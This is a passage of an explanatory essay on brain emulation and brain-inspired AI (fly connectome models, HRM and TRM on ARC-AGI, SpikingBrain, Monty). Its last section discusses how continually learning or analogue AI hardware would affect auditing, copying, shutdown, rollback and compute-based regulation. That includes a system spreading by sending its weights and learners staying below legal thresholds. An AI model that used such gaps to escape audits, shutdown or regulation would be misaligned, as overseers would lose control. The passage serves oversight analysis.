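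The announcement came without a scientific paper or code. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the company later explained in a blog post that it had combined existing models of the brain and the body, which made neuroscientists' objections stronger. One objection was that the system seemed to have no model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Carboncopies, which promotes uploading and so has little reason to belittle a real success, argues that the body model had its own stabilisers and preset walking cycles, which could turn even random signals into steps.

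Two weeks after the announcement, another group answered it with a deliberately absurd experiment, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring to the body of a fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They kept the worm's connections fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a separate network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The fly walked very realistically, although a worm has no legs and its whole nervous system has fewer motor neurons than a fly uses for its legs alone.

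Brunton and colleagues conclude that the trained network did all the learning and that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain. They didn't test a random network, and the reviewers whose comments eLife published with *The digital sphinx* asked for that control. One reviewer pointed out that worms and flies both move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. Another wrote that the warning should cover every model with many trained parameters, regardless of the training method.

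The experiment makes a video of a walking fly almost worthless as evidence, though it doesn't establish that Eon's fly worked the same way. Eon says its fly relied on the brain model rather than on reinforcement learning. It could answer much of the criticism by shuffling the fly's connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, and checking whether the fly still behaves normally.

### Why training adds ability without accuracy

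Usually many different sets of connection strengths give a model the same output, and training may find any of them. Suppose a signal x passes through two connections in a row, with unknown strengths a and b, so that the output is abx. If an input of 1 should produce 6, training might find a = 2 and b = 3, or a = 1 and b = 6, since both fit perfectly. Now suppose the cell between the two connections receives an extra input of 1 from elsewhere. The output becomes b(a + 1), which is 9 for the first pair and 12 for the second. If the brain uses the first pair, a model with the second will match it on the training task but give the wrong output under new conditions like this one.

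Zanichelli and colleagues draw a related distinction between a simulation, which matches what a brain does, and an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up.

A good wiring map helps because it leaves fewer numbers to set during training. Lappalainen and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They treated one network as the "brain", gave a second network the same connections but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. The activity of matching units in the two networks had a correlation of 0.85 when the first network had 10% of its possible connections, but only 0.38 when it had 80%. When the second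 network was also given rough measurements of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case.

So training can improve accuracy if the wiring is sparse and researchers know what the circuit is for, as they do with a fly's motion detectors. Nobody could specify the equivalent task for the part of a cortex that holds one person's memories, and an upload with the wrong memories would be a failure even if it were intelligent. As Eth argued, makers of brain-like AI have no original to match. They can therefore fill every gap by training and keep whatever works.

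### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) is a mapping project that the US intelligence agencies' research arm funded partly in the hope of finding better learning algorithms. Its results, published in 2025, map a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Before mapping the tissue, the researchers had already recorded the activity of tens of thousands of the same cells while the mouse watched videos.

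Using both kinds of data, the team found that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect to each other. Hebb's rule would produce this pattern, because cells that are often active together would strengthen their connections. But the cells could also respond alike because they were connected from the start, and researchers can't distinguish these explanations from a single map. To identify a learning rule, they would need to observe the same synapses before and after the animal learned something, and record the signals that reached them in between.

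MICrONS therefore describes cortex much better than earlier work did, but it hasn't produced the learning method its funders hoped for. It also doesn't settle whether the cortex has one general learning method, as Byrnes believes, because it covers only visual areas.

### How far away are a mouse and a person?

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that photographing a mouse's brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that software has since made proofreading a cubic millimetre about as cheap as photographing it. If this also held for a whole mouse brain, the total would be around half a billion dollars.

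A map of the human brain is much further off. At $100 per neuron, mapping 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Doing it for $1 billion would require cutting the cost to about a cent per neuron. Even with the best compression so far, the images would take up around 16 million terabytes. The largest human sample mapped at this level of detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. People have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

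Computing power is a smaller problem, at least for a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. Four to seven of the largest GPUs could hold that much, although passing signals between them might slow the model down.

Measurements of living brains are harder to get than maps or computers. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts reached about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons, mostly too slowly to catch single spikes. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, just over 1% of the total. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect whole-brain recording in mammals to be feasible for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, then applying the result to maps of larger brains. This could work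 if a mouse's synapses follow roughly the same rules as a fly's, but nobody knows yet whether they do.

Researchers also need to stimulate neurons and measure what follows. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests that the fly's brain works largely through small groups of neurons that hardly affect one another, so researchers could study each group separately. Other analyses of the same wiring map found short paths between almost any two neurons, and only experiments can determine how far signals travel along them.

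The overview of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes faithful models of brains with under a million neurons as plausible within the decade, at a cost of no more than a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a simulation of a human brain "likely a few decades" away. Both forecasts come from people in the field and may be optimistic. However, fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so more money could speed up progress considerably.

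Partial models have arrived well before uploads, as Bostrom and Eth would have expected. Models of a fly's reflexes and motion detectors already run, while no one has uploaded a mouse, let alone a person. Bostrom and Eth also predicted that such work would lead to brain-like AI, but this has little support so far. The fly models explain particular circuits, and engineers already had good ways to detect motion. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses the fly's wiring to predict which cells detect the orientation of lines. If the predictions are right, they will be a success for connectomes, but convolutional networks have detected lines for decades.

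Training could still produce the spillover. A company with an incomplete map of a mouse's cortex could train the missing parts to do something profitable, and would end up with brain-like AI rather than an uploaded mouse. But the sphinx gives reason to doubt that the map would contribute much. If a network containing a worm's wiring can be trained to walk, engineers may do just as well without any animal's wiring. A map would give them a clear advantage only if it helped a machine learn faster or from less data, and a learning rule would probably help more with that than any fixed wiring.

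## From 2025 to 2026: new brain-inspired networks against conventional ones

Some engineers copy a general principle of the brain, as Fukushima did, rather than its wiring map. Since 2025 several teams have claimed that a network designed this way can match or beat conventional ones, including some thousands of times larger. In the case outsiders have tested most thoroughly, the scores were largely real, but the brain-inspired part contributed little to them.

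### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps before it has to produce some output. Language models get round this by writing out their intermediate steps as text. Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, tried running small networks over and over and keeping the intermediate results as numbers inside the machine. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a system (HRM for short) with a fast network L and a slow network H:

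z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every few steps

Here x is the puzzle, and z_L and z_H are the two networks' internal states. L works for a few steps while H stays the same. H then updates itself from L's result, which gives L a new starting point. The program reads its answer from z_H and can repeat the process up to 16 times, each time starting where it stopped. Both networks are small transformers.

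Three features of the brain motivated this design. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower ones, the brain has slow rhythms (4 to 8 cycles a second) and fast ones (30 to 100), and its areas send signals back to one another. Wang and colleagues also simplified the training. Ordinary backpropagation through a repeating network has to store every intermediate state, which they consider biologically implausible. They instead corrected only the last step of each network, which needs much less memory and, they think, is closer to what synapses could do.

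HRM was tested on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has two or three examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. With only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, HRM scored 40.3% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2%. HRM also did well on hard Sudokus and large mazes, where the language models scored zero. The paper's abstract overstates the Sudoku result. It describes nearly perfect performance from 1,000 examples, but HRM scored 55% with that many, and the nearly perfect results came from training on 3.8 million.

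Wang and colleagues then looked for a resemblance to a mouse's brain. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λ is the variance in one direction. If the activity spreads equally over ten directions, PR is 10, and if nearly all of it lies in one direction, PR is close to 1. After training on Sudokus, HRM's slow network had a PR of 90 and its fast network had a PR of 30, a ratio of about 3. In the mouse cortex, the ratio between high and low areas is 2.25. Before training, the two networks had almost the same PR, so the difference came from learning.

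Wang and colleagues admit that this evidence is only correlational. There may also be a simpler explanation. The program reads its answer from the slow network, and every Sudoku has a different answer, so the slow network's activity would probably vary in many directions whether or not it worked like a cortex.

### ARC Prize takes the model apart

The HRM paper attracted millions of views on social media, so ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzles, checked its results. The foundation's analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that HRM scored 32% on puzzles kept off the internet. That is lower than the published score but too high for a model that had only memorised the public puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, it scored 2%, which ARC Prize doesn't regard as meaningful progress.

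ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two networks | About 5 points lower, and no lower with a single pass |
| One round of revision instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | About twice as high |
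| No training puzzles except the 400 in the test | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |

HRM's two-speed hierarchy, its most brain-like feature, added at most about 5 points. The real gain may be smaller, because ARC Prize didn't tune the transformer and HRM did more computation. Most of the score came from the outer loop, in which the system feeds its answer back in and revises it. The loop helped mainly during training. A network trained with many rounds of revision scored over 15 points higher even when tested with only one pass.

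The fourth row of the table needs explaining because HRM never receives a puzzle's examples when it answers. Each puzzle has an identifying code, and during training HRM learns from the examples which change each code stands for. It never sees the correct answers to the test, so this isn't cheating. But HRM can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training data unless it is trained again, whereas a person or a language model can read the examples and answer at once. HRM therefore learns from little data in a much narrower sense than people do.

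### A smaller network without the biology

In October 2025, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) removed the hierarchy altogether. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), built at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, has a single network of two layers and about 7 million weights. The model keeps a proposed answer y and working notes z. The network updates the notes six times, each time using the puzzle, the answer and the previous notes. It then updates the answer from the notes and repeats the cycle.

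She argues that HRM had been doing this all along. Its slow state was simply the current answer, its fast state was the working, and no theory of the cortex is needed to explain why there are two. TRM beat HRM on all four tests:

| Test | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudokus | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% |

The Sudoku score comes from a variant without attention, which solved none of the mazes, so the column doesn't describe one all-round model.

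Jolicoeur-Martineau also added some of HRM's features back to TRM. On Sudokus, using separate networks for the two jobs reduced TRM's score from 87.4% to 82.4%. Splitting the notes into several levels reduced it to 77.6%. Correcting only the last step, the shortcut that Wang and colleagues had defended as more biologically plausible, reduced it to 56.5%, almost as low as HRM's score. Backpropagation through the whole cycle of updates worked far better, although it is less like anything a brain is known to do.

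Defenders of brain-inspired design can fairly point out that the most useful feature, repeated processing with feedback, was also on Wang and colleagues' list of things brains do. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes HRM's gains largely to this repetition and not to the hierarchy. But engineers didn't need the brain to find it. ARC Prize notes that an earlier conventional design, the Universal Transformer, already had a similar loop.

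TRM won first place in the paper awards of the foundation's 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Third place went to CompressARC, which trains a new network on each puzzle by looking for the shortest description of it. ARC Prize reports that it scored 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, with no training data beyond the puzzle itself. Its main idea comes from the mathematics of data compression, so biology is not the only source of methods that can learn from few examples.

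### How the small networks compare with language models

Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper compares TRM with the language models of 2025. On ARC-AGI-1, TRM beat DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion weights and scored 15.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0%. But xAI's Grok 4 had already reached 66.7% on that test and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

Language models have since far outscored the small networks. In 2026 ARC Prize verified ARC-AGI-1 scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Gemini cost $0.52 per puzzle, whereas HRM's verified run had cost $1.48 per puzzle and scored a third as high.

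That price comparison is unfair to HRM, because HRM's $1.48 includes all of its training, while Gemini's $0.52 includes none. Training TRM for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four H100 GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is under $900, a tiny fraction of what a leading company spends to train a language model. A language model would be a poor choice for a laboratory that only needed to solve Sudokus.

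The number of weights exaggerates the difference in another way, though. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a small recursive model doesn't necessarily need little computation, because reusing weights saves memory but not arithmetic. TRM applies its network 7 times in each cycle, with 3 cycles in a round and up to 16 rounds, for a maximum of 336 applications per answer. Since the network has 7 million weights, TRM can do roughly as much arithmetic for each square of the grid as one pass through a conventional network with about 2.4 billion weights. For ARC it also repeats the whole process on 1,000 altered copies of the puzzle and takes the most common answer.

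### What spikes in SpikingBrain

HRM borrowed its layout from the brain, while SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses brain-like spikes in full-sized language models. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents one version with 7 billion weights and another with 76 billion. The team built both by changing parts of Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional transformer from Alibaba, and continuing its training.

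The biggest change was to attention. In a standard transformer, the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The 7-billion version alternates between layers that attend only to the last 4,000 tokens and layers that compress everything earlier into a fixed-size memory, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. Pan and colleagues compare the compressed memory to human memory.

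The spikes come in afterwards. For each signal x, the program calculates a whole number of spikes

s = round(x / V), with V = (average size of the signals) / k

where k is a setting that controls how many spikes there are. Suppose the average size is 0.5 and k is 2, so that V is 0.25. A signal of 0.8 becomes 3 spikes, which stand for 0.75. On a GPU, the program simply multiplies by the number 3. A neuromorphic chip could send real spikes. It could even give each time step the value of a binary digit, so that a count of around 250 would take 8 steps instead of 250.

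This neuron has no leak and is not simulated over time during training. Pan and colleagues removed both features because they make large networks slow and unstable to train. The simplified neuron does something close to ordinary rounding, a standard way to compress a language model. About 69% of the places in the spike sequence are still empty, and a suitable chip could skip them.

The team didn't run SpikingBrain on such a chip. They trained it on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, which is an achievement for a country with limited access to Nvidia's best products. The headline speed comes from tests on Nvidia H100s, where the 7-billion-parameter version began its reply to a text of 4 million tokens over 100 times sooner than Qwen2.5 would have. The team had to extrapolate Qwen's time for texts longer than 2 million tokens. The speed-up comes from the change in attention, which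 companies that make conventional language models have also been adopting.

The 7-billion-weight version scored 65.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74.2% for the original Qwen. Both scores are for models without spikes, so the loss came from the new attention rather than the rounding. The larger version came within two points of Qwen, but it has ten times as many weights and uses about 12 billion of them for each token.

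Pan and colleagues say that converting Qwen2.5 into SpikingBrain took only about 2% of the data needed to train such a model from scratch. That is useful to a team with a small budget. But SpikingBrain started with what Qwen2.5 had already learned from 18 trillion tokens, so the 2% figure doesn't mean that SpikingBrain learns from little data as a brain does.

A second version followed in April 2026. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted a newer and smaller Qwen model in under 7,000 GPU-hours and kept over 95% of its performance on average. One form of the new model runs on GPUs and uses ordinary 8-bit numbers without spikes. The other uses spikes and is meant for neuromorphic chips, where it would use a little over half the power of a comparable 8-bit design and lose less than 1% in performance. These figures come from simulating the hardware, and no spiking language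 model of this size has yet shown such a power saving on a real chip.

### Monty and continual learning

The NeuroAI researchers think the main weakness of today's AI is that it stops learning once its makers release it. Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project tries to fix this, unlike HRM and SpikingBrain. Its first system, Monty, is named after Mountcastle for his theory of the cortex. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a design in which every level learns from both movement and the senses.

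To learn a mug, Monty moves a sensor over its surface while a learning module maps what the sensor detects at each place, using coordinates fixed to the mug. The handle therefore keeps the same coordinates wherever the mug is in the room. Several modules can examine different places and vote on what the object is. To learn a teapot, Monty makes a new map and leaves the mug's map unchanged. A conventional network would adjust weights that both objects share, which is how new learning damages earlier learning.

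*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty learns objects quickly and one after another, recognises them robustly, and needs less computation than the deep networks it was compared with. This is the clearest case so far of a brain-inspired design doing something that conventional networks find hard. But recognising objects is a small part of intelligence, and objects suit Monty unusually well because they have fixed shapes. A language or a legal argument has no obvious equivalent of a handle's position on an object. The project presents the result only as a demonstration of potential.

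Other researchers are looking for a learning rule in the MICrONS map of mouse cortex. In May 2026 the Allen Institute described work by Denis Turcu and Stefan Mihalas, who noticed two distinct types of excitatory synapse in the map. They suspect that one type learns from local signals and the other from more global ones, and that a synapse can switch between them. They built a network that alternates between Hebb's rule and backpropagation, but had not yet published any results. Bostrom expected this kind of spillover from brain mapping, though Turcu and Mihalas took only the idea of two modes from the map and supplied the two rules themselves.

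### Flourish

The largest investment in brain-inspired computing so far has gone to an American start-up called Flourish. In June 2026 WIRED reported that it had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Flourish hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm" and to build a system that runs on 50 watts or less. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) adds that the deal valued the company at $2.5 billion. One of its founders, the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, previously sold Meta a company with technology for controlling devices with a wristband.

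Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, to study cortical columns, the small repeated circuits that some neuroscientists consider the basic units of the cortex. It expects a breakthrough within five years. Before that, it wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices, and it is reportedly discussing a processor with a chipmaker. SiliconANGLE's coverage of the announcement mentions no working model, test score or power measurement, so there was nothing yet to compare with a language model.

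The money still matters, because it is close to what the Human Brain Project spent in ten years, and a company can spend all of it on one question. But money hasn't been the only obstacle, since MICrONS has yet to produce a learning rule.

According to Flourish, a server GPU uses about 30 times as much power as a brain, which would be 600 watts. But a GPU that serves 30 people at once uses 20 watts per person, the same as a brain, although a leading language model needs many GPUs.

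The brain's advantage is much larger in training. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years. Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly 370 times as much, and GPT-3 is small by today's standards. But its makers had to train it only once for all its users, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

### How much of the brain's advantage is left

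De novo AI is well ahead of anything brain-inspired on measured ability. The remaining case for copying the brain is that people learn from less data and keep learning, while using little power. Language models have narrowed some of these gaps more than others.

Their initial training still uses data wastefully. Children hear roughly 100 million words by their early teens, according to the estimate behind BabyLM, a competition to train language models on similar amounts of text. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. Children also learn from seeing, touching and moving, but few researchers think this accounts for the whole difference.

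Once trained, though, language models pick up new tasks quickly. They solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 from two or three examples per puzzle. In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve by exploring. The best language model at the time scored about 0.5%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions. That result counts against any 2025 argument that only a brain-like design could learn an unfamiliar task on the spot.

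Continual learning is the gap that has closed least. A language model can still keep what it works out during a conversation only in the text in front of it. Longer texts help, and SpikingBrain2.0 can hold over 10 million tokens on eight GPUs, about as many words as a child hears in a year. But Pan and colleagues trained the model on texts of at most about 512,000 tokens, and storing a year of conversation is different from learning from it. Byrnes expects this weakness to stop language models short of human-level ability. If he is right, brain-like AI could still get there first. Monty shows that a machine can keep learning about objects, but nobody has a brain-inspired system that keeps learning across the range of things a language model can handle.

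De novo AI will therefore most likely come first, then brain-like AI, then uploading, though it is much less certain that de novo AI will come first than that uploading will come last. The first two routes could also merge. Within four months of HRM's publication, another researcher had kept its useful loop, dropped the biology and got better scores. If Flourish or anyone else finds how the brain learns continuously, the companies that make language models could adopt the method just as quickly. The first human-level AI might then be a language model with one crucial part taken from the brain, and people would disagree about whether de novo or brain-like AI had come first.

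## Whether brain-like machines can be read, copied, stopped and counted

Today's language models keep the same weights after their makers have tested them. A model that learned continuously, as a brain does, would lose this advantage. The hardware partly determines how much that loss matters. It also affects whether engineers can read what a system has learned, copy it to another machine and measure how much training it has had.

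The table compares ordinary software on GPUs, digital neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2, and analogue chips that learn on the device and are often made of memristors.

| | Software on GPUs | Digital neuromorphic chip | Analogue chip that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Exact weights, hard to interpret | Exact weights in principle, but fewer ways to interpret spikes | Approximate settings, plus faults peculiar to each chip |
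| Copying | Exact | Exact in principle, between chips of one design | Approximate, usually followed by retraining |
| Stopping and restoring | A saved copy restores the tested system | The same, if the chip exports its full state | The restored system differs from the tested one |
| Counting | Operations are easy to count | Events are countable but differ from GPU operations | No agreed unit |

The evidence on analogue chips comes from small systems that recognise digits or play simple games, so any conclusion about a powerful brain-like AI on such a chip is conjecture.

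### Reading

On a GPU, engineers can export every weight and record every unit's activity. Digital neuromorphic chips also store their weights as exact numbers, so the same should be possible if the designers included a way to read the numbers out.

Analogue chips are harder to read. BrainScaleS-2, the successor to Heidelberg's wafer system, lets users set each synapse to one of 64 strengths and record the neurons' voltages, according to *Fast and energy-efficient neuromorphic deep learning with first-spike times* (2019). But because no two analogue circuits are identical, an auditor would need measurements of the particular chip as well as its settings. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) discusses a more extreme design, with a finished network built permanently into the hardware, and predicts that reverse-engineering it at microscopic scale would be practically impossible.

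Engineers also have to interpret what they read. Grad-CAM, a common way to explain a vision network's answer, uses the slopes of the units' responses to find which parts of the image mattered most. Spiking neurons have no usable slope, which also made them hard to train. *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals* (2021) introduced a method that avoids slopes by highlighting neurons whose spikes follow one another closely. *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) counted only two major earlier works on explaining spiking networks, and *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) still listed only a handful of methods.

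Spikes do make one kind of explanation easier. Because they are all-or-nothing, a logical formula can describe a small spiking network exactly. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) wrote such a formula for a network that classifies handwritten digits, then used a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, to find sets of pixels that guarantee the network's answer. For example, if 100 of an image's 784 pixels guarantee a "7", changing the other 684 can't change the answer. Unlike SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for an answer among the inputs, their method can't give credit to completely irrelevant pixels. But solvers can take exponentially longer as a formula grows, so the approach may not work on large networks.

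Papadopouli and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Events, Real Signals*, used a method from neuroscience to study a spiking network with 11.2 million weights, which they had trained to sort photographs into 100 categories. For each neuron, they identified the group of neurons in the previous layer that tended to fire at the same time as it did. The neuron was more likely to fire when more of this group fired together. The groups carried reliable information about the category only in the rare moments when many members fired at once. Adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a network, disrupted this pattern, so a monitor might be able to use the disruption as a warning. But these are correlations, like those that misled Jonas and Kording about their processor. Papadopouli and colleagues still have to test what happens when they interfere with a group, which is much easier in software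 than in a brain.

### Copying

Digital chips need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy so that every chip runs a program identically. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton (2023) considers giving up this uniformity and describes low-power analogue machines that would learn to exploit the quirks of their own components. He calls such computation mortal because the learned knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

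Suppose a network needs a weight of 1. On chip A, the component for that weight passes 10% too much current, so learning settles on a setting of 0.91, which acts as a weight of about 1. On chip B, the same component passes 10% too little, so the setting copied from A acts as a weight of 0.91 × 0.9, or about 0.82. A setting of 1 would have acted as 0.9 on B, which is closer to the weight the network needs. Learning corrected for A's fault, and that correction made the setting less suitable for B.

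Such a machine needs a learning rule that works without a model of its components. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes one candidate, equilibrium propagation. The circuit settles once on its own, then again while a weak force nudges its outputs towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across it in the two states. No program has to calculate the corrections, so engineers would have no central record of them unless they built one.

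Learning on the chip doesn't always overcome the faults. *Unsupervised local learning based on voltage-dependent synaptic plasticity* (2025) simulated a network that used a different local rule. When the memristors' switching voltage varied by 20%, the network's accuracy fell from 82% to 56%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, measured how poorly a trained system can perform when copied to other hardware of the same design. They used memristors to transform recordings of spoken digits, and trained only a final layer, the readout, to name the digit. Three readouts, each trained on a different set of memristors, scored 28.2%, 67.8% and 81.8% on a fourth set, where guessing would score about 10%. A single readout trained on all three sets scored 92.4% on the fourth without adjustment.

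So engineers can make copying work if they prepare for the variation, at least when new devices resemble the ones used in training. But the memristors in this experiment held no learned weights. Copying is harder when the analogue parts do hold them, and Ulmann and colleagues think such a network needs at least some retraining on each machine. Several of them work for a company that makes analogue computers, so they have no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

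In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018), researchers swapped settings among three analogue chips. The settings governed only how each chip learned, and each chip then learned a simple game from the beginning. The researchers concluded that the chips could serve as "drop-in replacements" for one another. A replacement chip could acquire the same skill, but it wouldn't inherit what the first chip had learned.

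Mortal computation would make a system harder to audit. Investigators couldn't replay an incident on a second machine and trust the result, and a safety test on one machine would be weaker evidence about the next. The system would also be harder to steal, and it would be harder for it to spread by sending its weights over the internet. Mortal systems also couldn't share what they learn the way digital ones can. Hinton points out that thousands of identical digital systems can learn from different data and share the results by averaging their weight changes.

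Hinton expects that an old machine could still pass on its knowledge by having a new one imitate its outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process". *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that human speech carries 39 bits a second. At that rate, it would take about 650,000 years to send the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each. A machine with a gigabit-per-second connection could send the same amount in nine days. This is only a rough comparison, because imitating outputs is different from sending weights, but machines might be able to teach each other much faster than people can.

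The LessWrong user "the gears to ascension" suggested in 2023 that engineers could also scan an analogue chip, make an imperfect copy and correct it by imitation. Nothing in principle rules out a digital copy either. Ulmann and colleagues explain that analogue computers can't compute anything that digital ones can't, if the result has to hold up despite small errors. Mortality would therefore slow the spread of a dangerous system, perhaps by a lot, but it can't be relied on to prevent it.

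### Stopping and restoring

Cutting the power stops any of these machines if people can reach it and no copies are running elsewhere. It doesn't remove the fault that prompted the shutdown, because memristors keep their settings without power and digital systems usually have a saved copy.

A safety test covers the system as it was on the day. If a language model's weights stay fixed, a test from January still applies to the same weights in June, although new instructions or stored notes can change what the model does. For a system that keeps learning, suppose that each day's learning has a 0.5% chance of undoing something the test had confirmed. After n days, the chance that the result no longer holds is

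1 − 0.995ⁿ

This comes to 3% after a week, 14% after a month and 84% after a year. The 0.5% is invented, but Fellous and colleagues report that continual learning damages a language model's earlier training. If so, its training in safe behaviour could suffer too.

The makers could retest the system every week, or save its state regularly and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Each save would have to contain everything that affects the system's behaviour, including any temporary values the learning rule uses. The makers would also need a save from before the fault began, which is difficult if the fault stays hidden for months, and they would lose whatever the system had learned since. Storage is a smaller problem. A system with as many synapses as a brain would need about 100 terabytes per save. Keeping nine saves, from roughly 1, 2, 4 and 8 days ago and so on back to 256,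 would take 900 terabytes, which a large company could easily afford.

Restoring an analogue chip is less reliable. *OpenMENA* (2025), which describes a circuit board for memristor chips, reports that errors remain after engineers write weights into the grid, partly because memristors disturb their neighbours. The remedy, adjusting other parts of the network, may restore its accuracy, but the result isn't exactly the system that passed the safety test, so someone would have to test it again. Even a chip that has stopped learning can change, because its conductances drift.

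Memristors also wear out. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, assumes that each one survives between a million and a billion cycles. A synapse that changed once a second would reach that limit in between 12 days and 32 years. Wear is a more serious obstacle to continual learning than to occasionally restoring a saved state, which takes relatively few changes.

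### Counting

Some laws use the amount of computation used to train an AI model as an early sign that it may be dangerous. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change this figure and can also designate a model as posing systemic risk for other reasons, such as its capabilities.

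A machine that learned as efficiently as a person might stay below the threshold. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses handles one event a second, then over 30 years, or 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, the total is

10¹⁴ × 1 × 9.5 × 10⁸ = 9.5 × 10²² events

These events aren't the operations the law counts. In *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, Rager and Webster estimate that one synaptic operation is equivalent to about ten conventional ones. They based this ratio on how many operations a spiking network and a convolutional network needed to recognise handwritten digits, and warn that it could differ for other tasks. At that ratio, 30 years of learning comes to about 10²⁴ conventional operations, a tenth of the threshold.

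The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain, usually given as 10¹⁵ operations a second, leads to the same total:

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ = 9.5 × 10²³ operations

The agreement adds little support, because his estimate also relies partly on counting synapses and spikes. If the right figure were ten or eleven times higher, the total would reach the threshold, and estimates of the brain's computing power can easily be off by that much. So a human-level learner could fall below 10²⁵, but the calculation can't show that it would.

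Continual learning creates another difficulty because training never ends. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a single system would need over 300 years to reach 10²⁵ operations. A thousand digital copies that pooled what they learned would together reach that total in under four months. If regulators counted only the training before release, they would miss all the operations performed afterwards.

Analogue chips have no obvious unit of computation to count. A circuit that settles continuously has no separate steps, and its running time doesn't show how much computation it has done, because engineers can make the same circuit do the same calculation faster. Ulmann and colleagues recommend measuring the length of the path that the circuit's variables trace, which doesn't depend on speed. This unit is mathematically sound, but an inspector would have trouble measuring it on a chip with billions of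 components.

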